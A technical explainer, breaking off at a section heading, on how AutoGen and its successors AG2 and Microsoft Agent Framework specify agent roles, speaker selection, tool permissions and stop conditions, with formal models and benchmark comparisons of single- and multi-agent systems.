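# Programmable conversation graphs for AI agents: how AutoGen and its successors specify roles, tools and stop conditions

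## What AutoGen is and what a conversation graph is

AutoGen is an open-source framework for building applications in which several AI agents work on a task by sending each other messages. Researchers at Microsoft Research, Pennsylvania State University, the University of Washington and Xidian University introduced it in August 2023. A developer specifies which agents take part, what each may do, which one acts after which, and when the exchange ends, and the framework then runs the exchange. Two later frameworks, AG2 and Microsoft Agent Framework, descend from AutoGen, and some of the original researchers run AG2.

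In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons to expect that using several agents would work. Chat models can take up feedback, so one agent can correct another. The same model behaves differently under different instructions, so agents with different instructions can combine abilities. And models had already done better on hard tasks when the tasks were split into smaller ones. These reasons make the design plausible, but they don't show when using several agents works better than using one, because none of this requires a framework and a single agent can also split up a task.

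### Model calls, agents and messages

A large language model takes text as input and produces text as output. Each request to the model is a *model call*. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps nothing between calls, so to continue a conversation, software has to store the earlier messages and send them again with each call. The text the model returns also does nothing by itself. If the model writes a Python script, other software has to run it.

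An *agent* is a program unit that receives and sends messages and may use tools. It usually relies on a language model, but in AutoGen it can also rely on a person at a keyboard or on code that runs scripts, with or without a model. Two agents often use the same model with different instructions.

The 2023 version of AutoGen came with a ready-made pair of agents. The `AssistantAgent` calls a language model. The `UserProxyAgent` stands in for the user and can ask a person for input or run code.

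Suppose a user wants to know how many prime numbers lie below 10,000. The user proxy sends the question to the assistant. The framework adds the assistant's standing instructions (the *system message*) to the question and makes a model call, which returns a short script. The framework delivers the script to the user proxy, which gives the person a chance to reply and runs the script if the person enters nothing. Say a misspelled variable causes an error. The user proxy sends the error text back to the assistant, whose default instructions tell the model to fix errors and write the code again. The second model call includes the failed script and the error, and it returns a corrected script. The user proxy runs this script and sends the output, 1229, to the assistant, which replies with the answer and the word TERMINATE. The software detects that word and sends no further reply.

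This exchange is one *run*. Its *transcript*, the ordered record of messages and tool results, has six entries: the question, the first script, the error, the second script, the printed number and the final answer. In the framework Wu and colleagues designed, an agent automatically replies to the sender of each message it receives unless a termination condition holds, so the run needed no separate controller.

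The example combined steps carried out by software with instructions to the model. The software ran the script, and if the developer had set a maximum number of automatic replies, it would have enforced that limit whatever the model wrote. Correcting the script and writing the closing word depended on the model following its instructions. Models usually do this, but the software doesn't force them to. Much of what can go wrong in a multi-agent system comes from developers mistaking an instruction for an enforced rule.

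In the prime-number example the model wrote an entire program. It does less in a *tool call*, which is a structured request for software to run a named function with given arguments. AG2's example is a function called `get_weekday`. A user writes that they were born on 25 March 1995 and asks what day of the week that was. The model returns a request that names the function and supplies the date. The framework runs the function, adds the result (Saturday) to the transcript and calls the model again to phrase an answer. A model with only this tool can choose the date but not the code that runs.

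In the older AutoGen-style interface, a developer registers a tool with two agents, one whose model proposes the call and one that executes it. In AG2's current version, a single agent proposes and executes the call.

### A graph of three agents

Now add a reviewer to the example, so that there are three agents: a writer that produces scripts, a runner that executes them, and a reviewer that reads the script and its output. A *conversation graph* has the agents as its nodes and the permitted passages of control between them as its edges, with conditions on the edges where needed. For these three agents it could look like this:

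- from the writer to the runner, always;
- from the runner back to the writer, if the script ended in an error;
- from the runner to the reviewer, if the script ran to the end;
- from the reviewer back to the writer, if the reviewer asks for changes;
- from the reviewer to the end of the run, if the reviewer approves.

The missing edges also restrict the conversation. The writer has no edge to the reviewer, so a script must be run before it can be reviewed, and no edge to the end, so the writer cannot end the conversation itself. Because the graph has loops, if the model never finds the error, the writer and the runner will pass the same broken script back and forth until some limit outside the conversation stops them.

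Some edge conditions are more reliable than others. Software can test directly whether a script ended in an error, because the operating system reports it. Approval is a model's judgement, and software can only look for an agreed word or field in the reviewer's message. If the reviewer approves a bad script, the run can end on that script even though the software followed the edge correctly.

All of this assumes that software makes the agents follow the graph. A developer can instead describe the order in the instructions and let a model pick the next agent. AutoGen offered this from the beginning in its group chat, where a manager chooses the next speaker and sends that speaker's reply to everyone else. An older version of AG2's introduction includes a group chat in which a teacher, a lesson planner and a reviewer prepare a lesson on the solar system for a fourth-grade class. The planner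 is described as creating or revising plans, and the reviewer as giving one round of feedback. The manager's model is guided by these descriptions but doesn't have to follow them. The software ends the chat when a message contains "DONE!" or after 20 rounds. Drawn as a graph, this chat has an edge between every pair of agents.

### What a framework adds to a hand-written loop

A programmer can build the two-agent example without any framework. In outline:

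```python
messages = [instructions, task]
for turn in range(10):
    reply = call_model(messages)
    messages.append(reply)
    if "TERMINATE" in reply:
        break
    messages.append(run_code(reply))
```

The list `messages` is the transcript. The test for TERMINATE is a *stop condition*, a test that ends or pauses the conversation when it is met. The number 10 is a *bound*, a limit that applies whatever the model writes. A fixed order of steps needs little more than this. The package page for Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026) has an example in which a few lines of ordinary Python call a writer, then a reviewer, then the writer again to improve an advertising slogan.

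The loop becomes awkward when a run branches, has agents working at the same time, waits a day for someone's approval or has to resume after a crash. For these cases, Microsoft (2026) lists a workflow engine that branches on conditions, runs steps in parallel and merges their results. The engine can also save checkpoints so that an interrupted run can resume. The framework also has ready-made patterns for ordering agents, support for human approvals, connections to models from several companies, and *middleware*, code that intercepts each step to log, filter or modify it without changing the agents' instructions.

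Microsoft calls the resulting workflows "deterministic, repeatable processes". That is a fair description of the engine, which takes the same branch whenever it receives the same result. But a model may return different text when the workflow runs again, and the engine may then take another branch.

A framework does not necessarily end a conversation either. AG2's current introduction connects a planner and a reviewer through a "conversation" channel, which never closes by itself. Both agents answer every message they get, so they would keep replying to each other without code to stop them. The example therefore includes a small hand-written function that watches the log until four messages have been exchanged, and the developer's code then closes the channel.

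### From AutoGen to its successors

AutoGen's first public preview followed the paper in September 2023. In November 2024 the project split. On the 11th, a group around Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, both authors of the paper, announced that it was "evolving" AutoGen into AG2 under a new organisation. Three days later, in Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024), the company answered that the official code was still in its own repository, that it was still maintaining version 0.2, and that it had recently introduced version 0.4. (A fork is a copy of a program's code that other people develop separately.)

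AG2 then kept the 0.2 design for another year and a half, while Microsoft replaced it. Microsoft launched version 0.4 on 17 January 2025 in the post *AutoGen reimagined*, which called it "a complete redesign". The new version has two layers. The lower layer, Core, is event-driven, so agents are separate units that react to messages as they arrive and can run on different machines. The upper layer, AgentChat, offers preset agents and teams and replaces version 0.2. Two kinds of team, one that takes turns in a fixed order and one that selects each speaker, cover what the old group chat did.

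The redesigned AutoGen was Microsoft's main framework only briefly. AutoGen (2025) reached version 0.7.5 on 29 September 2025, two days before the first preview of Microsoft Agent Framework appeared. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu explained that the company was merging AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other library for building language models into applications. He promised that AutoGen would continue to get critical bug fixes and security patches, but no significant new features. In a README for Microsoft's *AutoGen* from after the release of Agent Framework 1.0, the maintainers call the project "community managed going forward" and direct new users to Agent Framework. It is unclear whether Microsoft still stands by its promise of security patches.

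Agent Framework 1.0 appeared on the Python Package Index on 2 April 2026. Microsoft announced it the next day and committed to keeping its interfaces stable. New versions have come out almost weekly since. The November 2026 release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), still label some changes as breaking, mostly in integrations, declarative workflows and telemetry.

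AG2 published its own version 1.0 on 27 July 2026. Wang and Wu (2026), in *ag2 1.3.4*, warn that it is not a drop-in upgrade because the agent model, the orchestration and the imports all changed. The old classes remain available as AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*. Anyone installing Classic should check the package name, which is `autogen` in the *Release History* but `ag2-classic` on the newer package page.

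In late November 2026 the lines stood as follows.

| Line | Main building blocks | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | AgentChat agents and teams, on Core | 0.7.5 (September 2025) | Maintenance mode, community managed |
| AG2 Classic | `ConversableAgent`, `GroupChat` | 0.14 (June 2026), the last feature release | Critical and security fixes only |
| AG2 | `Agent`, with a hub and channels | 1.3.4 (22 November 2026) | Active development |
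| Microsoft Agent Framework | `Agent`, with graph workflows | Python 1.26.0 (12 November 2026); .NET 1.28.0 (6 November 2026) | Active development |

Other widely used frameworks specify control differently. In LangGraph, the developer explicitly defines a graph of functions that are joined by edges and that read and update a shared state. CrewAI groups agents with described roles into a "crew", which works through a list of tasks in order or under a manager agent. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, control passes mainly by *handoff*, in which an agent's model makes a tool call to transfer control to another named agent. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) arranges agents in a tree, where a parent runs its children in sequence, in parallel or in a loop, or a model chooses which one continues.

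Code written for one version of AutoGen often fails on another, so every example needs a version number. From here on, "AutoGen" without a number means the AgentChat interface as of 0.7.5. "AutoGen 0.2" means the earlier interface with `ConversableAgent` and `GroupChat`. AG2 Classic preserves the main classes of that earlier interface.

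## How a conversation can serve as a program

Wu and colleagues call their approach *conversation programming*. The developer specifies computation and control flow. *Computation* is what an agent does to produce a reply, such as calling a model or running a script. *Control flow* is the order in which agents act and the conditions under which they do so. Both depend on the conversation, because an agent bases its reply on the messages it has received, and the content of those messages helps determine which agent acts next.

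In the 2023 design, control flow depends on *auto-reply*, which the two agents used to answer each other in the prime-number example. An agent produces each reply by calling `generate_reply`, and the developer decides what this function does by registering *reply functions*. The built-in ones call a model, run code or ask a person. A custom one might hold a conversation with another agent before it answers the original sender. Once these functions are registered, a single opening message starts the whole exchange. This keeps small programs short, but the code doesn't list the order of turns in any one place, so a reader has to reconstruct it from several agents' reply functions.

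Developers can write control flow in ordinary language or in code. In the prime-number example, the instruction to fix errors was written in ordinary language, while a maximum number of automatic replies would have been set in code. Control can also pass from code to language, when a reply function calls a model to decide what should happen next, and from language to code, when the model makes a tool call.

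In a question-answering program by Wu and colleagues, the model's reply determines whether the software fetches more text. One agent searches a collection of documents and sends the passages closest to the question to an assistant. The assistant's instructions tell the model to write "UPDATE CONTEXT" if the passages don't contain the answer. When the software finds that phrase, it fetches the next passages and asks again, which happened for about 19.4% of the test questions.

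AutoGen's chess program shows why the choice between language and code matters. A board agent checked every proposed move against the rules and returned an error if the move was illegal. When the researchers removed the board agent and only told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games.

### A formal model

A *specification* of a conversation has these parts:

- a set of agents, each with its instructions, its tools and usually a model;
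- a speaker-selection rule, `select`, which takes the transcript and returns the next agent;
- tool permissions, `allow`, which take an agent, a proposed tool call and the transcript and return yes or no;
- a stop condition, `stop`, which takes the transcript and returns yes or no.

Software runs the specification in a loop:

```python
transcript = [task]
while not stop(transcript):
    agent = select(transcript)
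    entries = take_turn(agent, transcript, allow)
    transcript = transcript + entries
```

In `take_turn`, the software sends the agent's model its instructions and as much of the transcript as the agent may read. If the reply contains a tool call, the software checks `allow` before running the tool. The new entries are the agent's message and any tool results. For an agent without a model, `take_turn` runs code or asks a person.

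*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a workflow as a graph whose nodes are agents, each with a model, a system prompt and a set of tools, and whose edges can have routing conditions. At each step, the workflow selects an agent, queries its model, runs a tool if necessary and adds the result to the history. AutoGen's auto-reply fits this loop too. It has no function named `select`, but it selects the agent that received the last message to speak next.

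### Three turns

For example, the writer, runner and reviewer from the earlier graph could work together to find the largest prime number below 10,000. The runner has no model and is the only agent with permission to execute code. The stop condition is that the reviewer wrote APPROVED in its latest message.

| Turn | Result of `stop` | Agent that `select` returns | Entry added to the transcript |
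|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Writer, because the last entry is the task | A script that tests numbers downwards from 9,999 |
| 2 | No | Runner, because the last entry is a script | No error; output 9973 |
| 3 | No | Reviewer, because the script ran without error | APPROVED |

The software then tests the stop condition a fourth time, gets yes and leaves the loop without selecting another speaker. If the reviewer's model had also requested to run its own script, `allow` would have returned no, whatever reason the request included.

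### Where chance enters

In this example `select`, `allow` and `stop` are ordinary code and give the same result for the same transcript. The writer's and the reviewer's messages are different, because a model normally draws its text at random from a probability distribution that depends on its input. The probability of a whole run is the product, over all turns, of the probability that this agent speaks and the probability that it then produces these entries:

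P(run) = ∏ P(speaker | transcript so far) × P(entries | speaker, transcript so far)

A coded selection rule chooses each speaker deterministically, but the path through the graph still varies between runs. If the writer's scripts run without error four times out of five, the same rule gives the third turn to the reviewer in 80% of runs and to the writer in the other 20%.

If a model picks the next speaker or judges whether the work is done, `select` or `stop` also introduces randomness. Tools can add more, since a web search may return different results tomorrow. If agents work at the same time, which the simple loop above doesn't allow, the order in which their messages arrive can also vary.

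### Chat logs, call graphs and pipelines

A chat log records one run, while a specification determines which runs are possible and how likely each one is. The log of the three turns doesn't show whether code forced the runner to follow the writer or a model chose the runner to go next, and only code would guarantee the same order in another run.

An ordinary function-call graph connects each function to the functions it calls. A called function receives arguments and returns to its caller when it finishes. In the conversation graph, the runner can pass control to the reviewer without returning to the writer, and the reviewer may receive the entire transcript instead of a few arguments. The choice of edge can also depend on a sentence that a model has just written.

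A data pipeline moves data through stages in one direction. For example, a program might extract text from a document, translate it and save it. But a conversation can go back to an earlier agent when something fails. Wu and colleagues say that a task without such back-and-forth may not need AutoGen and can run as a one-way pipeline in another library.

### Two hard cases

Some programs fit the conversation model less neatly. Wu and colleagues built one in which a student works on a mathematics problem with an assistant. If the assistant can't solve it, its language model calls a function named `ask_for_expert` and writes an opening message. The function starts a separate conversation between a human expert and the expert's own assistant, then returns only the final message to the student's assistant.

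The student's transcript therefore contains a request and an answer, whether the expert exchanged two messages or two hundred. This can be modeled as one run inside another, each with its own agents, selection rule, permissions and stop condition. The outer run's limits and permissions don't apply to the inner run, which has none unless the developer sets them separately. The outer loop tests `stop` only between turns, so a limit of ten turns on the student's conversation doesn't limit the expert's. The outer `allow` checks whether the student's assistant may call `ask_for_expert`, but not which tools the expert's assistant may then use.

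Agents that share a file pose a harder problem. Suppose a planning agent runs a script that saves a spending plan, and a buying agent later runs a script that reads the plan and places orders. The transcript records "plan saved" and "orders placed" but not the plan itself. If someone edits the file between the two turns in one run but not in another, the runs will continue differently even though their transcripts were identical up to that point. So the transcript doesn't always determine what can happen next, and a stop condition that checks only the transcript can't detect a bad plan.

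For this, the model also needs an *environment*, which is the files, databases and other outside things that tools can read or change. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes a shared environment, which all agents act on, in its definition of an agent system. In the loop, `take_turn` would read and change the environment as well as add to the transcript. Developers can reduce the problem by making agents use the file only through tools that copy what they read and write into the transcript.

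### One agent or several

This programming model also works with a single agent, so it is not in itself a reason to use several. Wu and colleagues give three reasons for using several agents, which are that they can respond to feedback, combine their abilities and divide tasks. The main objection is that one agent with all the tools may do as well. A single agent gets feedback when its code fails, it can list subtasks and do them in turn, and software can change its instructions between calls to the language model.

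*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* states part of this objection as a proposition. If all agents use the same model, a program can keep one conversation and, at each step, insert the instructions of whichever agent would have spoken. This produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents if three conditions hold. The effects of tools must be deterministic given their inputs, the choice of speaker must depend only on the visible history and tool results, and the model must generate text deterministically or with shared randomness. The proof is that both arrangements send the same model the same text at every step. The file in the second hard case violates the first condition, because reading the same file name can return different contents.

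One conversation can also be cheaper. A model server can keep a *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. Suppose four agents take turns on a text that starts at 1,000 tokens (the word fragments models work with) and grows by 500 after each turn. If the agents don't share a cache, the server processes 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 + 2,500 = 7,000 tokens of input. If they do, it processes the first 1,000 and then 500 new tokens for each of the other three turns, or 2,500 in all. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini, the researchers found that a single agent could match the performance of workflows whose agents all use the same model, at lower cost.

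The proposition doesn't cover teams that use different models. It also compares transcripts, not what each agent is allowed to do. The single conversation in the proof still gives each role only that role's tools, whereas an ordinary single agent can use every tool. Separate agents can still be useful even if one agent performs equally well, for example to prevent the agent that reads web pages from sending payments.

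Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue against division from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its input, and *M* the messages that agents in a team compute from *C* and pass on. Processing *C* can't add information about *Y*, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who has *C* could produce the same messages and then decide as the team would. The lowest achievable error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*.

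This applies to the best possible use of *C*. Real models miss relevant passages in long or confusing inputs, so a team that filters the text first may do better, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. Having many tools to choose from can cause similar trouble. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent choosing from a library of skills comes close to multi-agent performance with far fewer tokens, but that its choices get worse past a certain capacity, especially when the skills are similar.

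### The results of 2023

Wu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether using more agents improves results, because they usually changed something else along with the number of agents. On the 5,000 test problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH, AutoGen's ready-made pair of agents solved 69.48% and GPT-4 on its own solved 55.18%. The second agent in the pair ran code, so the gain may come from calculating with Python. AutoGen also beat ChatGPT with its code interpreter, but that comparison covered only a sample of 120 hard problems.

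The researchers tested agents using GPT-3.5-turbo on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulated home. With one agent, the assistant, proposing actions and another carrying them out, the system completed 54% of the tasks on average. The researchers then studied failed attempts and wrote down the common sense that the model lacked, such as having to take an object before examining it. They added a third "grounding" agent that supplied these rules at the start and whenever the assistant proposed the same action three times in a row, and the average rose to 69%. The experiment didn't include a version in which code inserted the same rules into the assistant's input, so it doesn't show that the rules needed an agent to deliver them.

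Rebuilding OptiGuide, a program that answers questions about supply-chain decisions, in AutoGen shrank its core code from over 430 lines to 100. This is evidence that the framework saves programming work, but not that using more agents helps, since the new version merged the old code-writing and result-interpreting roles into a single writer.

### Controlled comparisons

A fair test must account for the extra model calls that a team of agents makes. Researchers have done this in different ways, and *PACE* (2026) notes that few published comparisons included a repeated-sampling baseline. In its own experiment, voting and debate start from the same five sampled answers, so they differ only in the messages the debaters exchange.

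In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld again, with the same number of tasks (134) and one small model (7 billion parameters). They used an automatic search to improve the instructions of a single agent and of a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, and gave both searches the same number of model calls. The single agent then completed 75.4% of the tasks and the team 76.9%. Their outcomes differed on only 16 tasks, nine in the team's favour and seven in the single agent's, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). During testing, the team used 32.2 model calls per task and the single agent 18.0.

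Better instructions alone had raised the single agent's score by 9.7 points. That fits the suspicion that much of the grounding agent's benefit in 2023 came from the written rules, though the comparison is loose because the model and search were different. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the team, but the team used nearly twice as many calls.

Tran and Kiela instead gave each system the same maximum number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. They compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct across four models and two question sets, while the best team design, debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared (42.6% against 42.3%). With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate was ahead. They then corrupted the input for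 one model. The single agent still led when random words or blanks replaced 30% of the tokens, but a team that worked in sequence did better at 70%. None of these tests used tools, so they provide limited evidence about agents that act.

Kim and colleagues tested agents with tools in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and compute budgets the same. Multi-agent performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on financial analysis, where a coordinator could split the work, to 70.0% worse on step-by-step planning in a game. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already exceeded about 45% accuracy. But their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation, so the 45% figure is too rough to use as a design threshold.

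*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the task matters so much. It describes a graph whose nodes are the steps of a run, not its agents. A later step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier step from the history makes the later action clearly worse. A *bridge edge* is a dependency whose removal splits the graph in two. In planning a trip, for example, choosing a train and finding a hotel may each take many steps, but the hotel search needs only the arrival station from the train search. That dependency is a bridge edge, and a good place to hand over to another agent.

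Splitting a run between agents at a bridge edge saves input. In a run of ten equally long steps, a single agent rereads 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 steps of text. Two agents with five steps each reread 10 + 10, and the second also rereads the one result it needs at each of its five steps, for a total of 25. Yuan and colleagues prove that a correct split at a bridge edge never increases the amount of input. The proof assumes that the whole run is known in advance and doesn't account for techniques that compress old text. During a real run, software has to predict where the bridge edges will be.

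Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, starts a new agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. Agents save their results, and other agents fetch them when needed. The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing multi-agent methods, all running on Codex CLI. Each team could have at most four agents, and subagents could not start others.

| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Existing multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
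|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.71 | 67.47–71.49 | 75.50 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.11 | 69.07–73.09 | 75.10 |
| NL2Repo Bench (writing a code repository) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.74 | 41.04–47.37 | 49.23 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.06 | 45.38–52.27 | 53.25 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.49 | 48.40–54.43 | 55.23 |
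| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.75 | 50.92–54.18 | 55.67 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.57 | 52.67–65.85 | 71.80 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.25 | 62.83–67.18 | 74.36 |

All three existing multi-agent methods scored below the single agent on both programming benchmarks with both models. On research and everyday tasks, at least two of the three scored above it, and all three did on AgentIF-OneDay with GPT-5.6 Luna. The single agent already scored well over 45 on AgentIF-OneDay, so the gains there are another reason not to treat Kim and colleagues' figure as a limit.

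The table gives no margins of error, so the differences of less than one point between SAIGE and the single agent on NL2Repo Bench mean little. The comparison also didn't equalise compute. On Deep Research Bench II with DeepSeek, SAIGE used slightly less input than the single agent but wrote 20 million tokens, compared with the single agent's 7 million. Going from four agents to six lowered SAIGE's score on AgentIF-OneDay from 71.80 to 64.02 and nearly doubled its input. The four-agent score dropped to 66.22 when agents couldn't fetch each other's saved results.

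Yuan and colleagues also examined DeepSeek runs that scored far below average. On research and everyday tasks, single agents stopped too early more often than teams did, because they lost track of the remaining steps as their input grew. On programming tasks, teams were more prone to what the researchers call local deadlock, in which agents wait for each other or repeat the same cycle without progress.

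In one such run, the task was to build the game Doom for a simulated MIPS processor. The right build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the division of the task didn't account for this. The build agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the failure, and the validation agent kept rebuilding and testing the result. Neither agent had the information needed to end the cycle.

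## Who speaks next

*Speaker selection*, written `select` in the formal model, is the rule that determines which agent acts next. The developer can fix the order in advance, or leave the choice to a separate model call, the agent that has just spoken or an orchestrator. A directed graph fixes some transitions between agents and can leave others open. The more of the order is left to a model, the less of it the developer knows before the run starts.

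### Fixed rotation

In AutoGen's `RoundRobinGroupChat`, one of the preset teams in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*, agents take turns in the order the developer listed them, and every message goes to all of them. With *n* agents, the agent at position ((*t* − 1) mod *n*) + 1 on the list speaks on turn *t*. The developer therefore knows the speaking order in advance, but not how many turns a run will take.

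When agents rotate, each gets a turn whether or not it has work to do. If a programmer, a tester and a translator rotate and the programmer needs three attempts, the translator also speaks three times. Each of those turns requires a model call and lengthens the text that the other agents read.

### Selection by a model

AutoGen's `SelectorGroupChat` calls a model before each turn to name the next speaker. The prompt contains the conversation so far and each candidate's name and short description. It leaves out the agents' system messages, so a vague description makes a poor choice more likely.

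By default, AutoGen leaves the previous speaker off the list of candidates. The model can still name that agent, and AutoGen will only log a warning. If the model fails to pick anyone in three attempts, the previous speaker goes again, or the first agent on the list goes if nobody has spoken yet.

Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* gives an example in which a planner, a web searcher and a data analyst answer a two-part question about a basketball player. The planner's description says it should go first, and the selector's prompt instructs the model to make sure the planner has assigned tasks before the others start. Neither instruction is enforced, but the model followed both in the published run, where the order was planner, searcher three times, analyst, planner.

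A developer can enforce part of this order with a selection function. Microsoft's function returns the planner whenever anyone else spoke last. Otherwise it returns `None`, which lets the model choose. This guarantees that the planner checks progress after every other agent's turn, but the chat takes more turns. AG2's *agentchat groupchat customized* describes an older group chat in which `None` ends the chat, so the same function would stop it after the planner's first turn.

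### Handoff

In AutoGen's `Swarm`, the current speaker chooses the next one. The developer gives each agent a list of agents it may hand off to, and the agent's model can transfer control to one of them. If it doesn't, the same agent speaks again. In Microsoft's example, Alice may hand off to Bob and has instructions to answer only questions about herself. When the user asks for Bob's birthday, Alice's model is supposed to hand off to Bob, whose instructions contain the date. Bob's list is empty, so he can't hand control back to Alice.

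The developer knows who can follow whom, but not whether or when a handoff will happen. The new speaker also has its own tools, so a handoff can change which actions are available.

### An orchestrator with a ledger

In Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, an orchestrator plans the work and chooses which agent acts next. It first writes a *task ledger* of known facts, guesses and a plan. As the work goes on, it records in a *progress ledger* whether the task is finished, whether the agents are repeating themselves or making progress, who should act next and what that agent should do.

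By default, AutoGen's version allows three stalls before the orchestrator has to make a new plan, and 20 turns in all. The model judges whether the team has stalled, while the software counts stalls and turns. If the orchestrator names an agent that doesn't exist, the software raises an error. `SelectorGroupChat` would continue with the previous speaker, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

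The developer knows the participants and the limits but not the order, which can change with every new plan.

### Directed graphs

AutoGen's team for directed graphs is called GraphFlow, and Microsoft still labels it experimental. Adapted from the example in Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)*, the edges between a writer, a reviewer and a publisher look like this:

```python
def approved(message):
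    return "APPROVE" in message.to_model_text()

def rejected(message):
    return not approved(message)

builder.add_edge(writer, reviewer)
builder.add_edge(reviewer, publisher, condition=approved)
builder.add_edge(reviewer, writer, condition=rejected)
builder.set_entry_point(writer)
```

After the reviewer speaks, the software runs both functions on the reviewer's message and follows the edge whose function returns true. The condition can also be a piece of text that the software looks for in the message.

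An edge back to an earlier agent creates a cycle without any special declaration. GraphFlow normally starts with the agents that have no incoming edge, but here every agent has one, so the last line sets the writer as the starting point.

The two conditions in this graph are opposites, so one of them always holds. Another of Microsoft's examples has one edge for messages containing "CONTINUE" and another for messages containing "STOP". If the model writes neither word, no edge applies. GraphFlow ends a run when no agent is left to execute, so it would end this run as if it had finished normally.

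When several edges lead to one agent, the agent waits for all of them by default. The developer can instead choose the "any" setting, which starts the agent as soon as one edge is ready. Suppose A sends a draft to B, B sends it to C for comments, and C sends it back to B. If B had to wait for both A and C, it would never start, because C can't speak until B has. The developer avoids this by putting the edges from A and C into separate *activation groups*, either of which can start B.

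The edges determine which agents act, but not what each agent reads. Every agent receives all messages unless the developer adds separate filters. In one of Microsoft's examples, a grammar editor and a style editor work on a paragraph "independently". In the published run, the grammar editor's input was 144 tokens and the style editor's was 263. The difference is close to the length of the grammar editor's reply (113 tokens), which suggests that the style editor's input included that reply.

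### Graphs in other frameworks

In Microsoft Agent Framework, the nodes are *executors*, which can be agents or ordinary functions. According to Ravi Chaganti's *Workflow fundamentals in Microsoft Agent Framework*, the framework's ready-made patterns for sequences, handoffs, group chats and ledger orchestration all run on the same graph engine.

That engine works in rounds called *supersteps*, as Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* explains. In each superstep, the engine delivers the waiting messages, runs the receiving executors in parallel, and waits for all of them to finish. Suppose one branch has three steps of a minute each and another has a single step of ten minutes. The first superstep takes ten minutes, so the three-step branch has to wait nine minutes before starting its second step. Its last two steps take a minute each, so both branches are done after twelve minutes. If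 the developer combines the three short steps into one executor, both branches are done after ten.

An edge condition in Agent Framework is a function that takes a message and returns true or false. The example in Microsoft's *Edges* sorts email. A model returns structured data with an `is_spam` field. One edge leads to a spam handler and another to an assistant that drafts a reply. If the software can't read the model's output, both conditions return false, and the email reaches neither the spam handler nor the assistant. The program then ends without printing anything, because a workflow counts as complete when no work is left. Developers can avoid this with a switch-case edge, which has a default target for messages that match no case.

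In LangGraph, a routing function can choose the next node by reading the shared state and returning that node's name. The current version of AG2 represents even a simple rotation of speakers as a transition graph.

The same graph can run differently in different software. In Strands Agents, another open-source framework, the TypeScript version runs a node once all its incoming edges are satisfied, while the Python version needs only one, according to Strands Agents' *Graph*. A publisher agent meant to wait for both a lawyer and an editor would do so in TypeScript, but in Python it could start after either one finished.

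### Forty-eight orders or two

Suppose the writer, the reviewer and the publisher are in an open group chat in which nobody speaks twice in a row. Any of the three can start, and each later turn has two candidates, so there are 3 × 2⁴ = 48 possible orders of five turns. In the graph above, the writer starts, the reviewer always follows the writer, and the publisher has no outgoing edge. Only two orders of five turns remain:

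- writer, reviewer, writer, reviewer, publisher;
- writer, reviewer, writer, reviewer, writer.

In one case, the reviewer approved the second draft. In the other, the reviewer rejected two drafts and the writer has just produced a third. The difference in the number of possible speaking orders grows as the conversation gets longer. At ten turns, the open chat allows 1,536 orders and the graph allows one.

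The same three agents have these possibilities under the other rules:

| Rule | Who decides | Orders of five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, starting with the writer | The developer | 1 |
| The graph above | The developer, except after the reviewer's turns | 2 |
| Handoffs along the graph's edges, starting with the writer | The current speaker's model | 23 |
| Model selection without repeats | The selector's model | 48 |
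| Ledger orchestrator | The orchestrator's model | 243 |

Handoffs allow 23 orders because an agent that doesn't hand off speaks again. The orchestrator can choose any of the three agents at each of the five turns, so it allows 3⁵ = 243. In practice `SelectorGroupChat` also allows 243, since its ban on repeats isn't strict.

These figures count possible orders, and a capable selector would avoid most of them. But in 35 of the 48, the publisher at some point speaks first or directly after the writer, so it could publish text that nobody has reviewed. The graph rules this out. It is also easier to test, because only the reviewer's turn has more than one possible successor. A low number of orders isn't enough by itself, though, because rotation allows only one, in which the publisher speaks third whether or not the reviewer approved.

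The graph also forbids some useful moves. A publisher that finds a broken link can't send the text back. The writer can't ask the publisher about a length limit before starting, and correcting a single letter takes another full review. The developer can add an edge for each of these cases, but has to think of the case first.

### The declared graph and the path of a run

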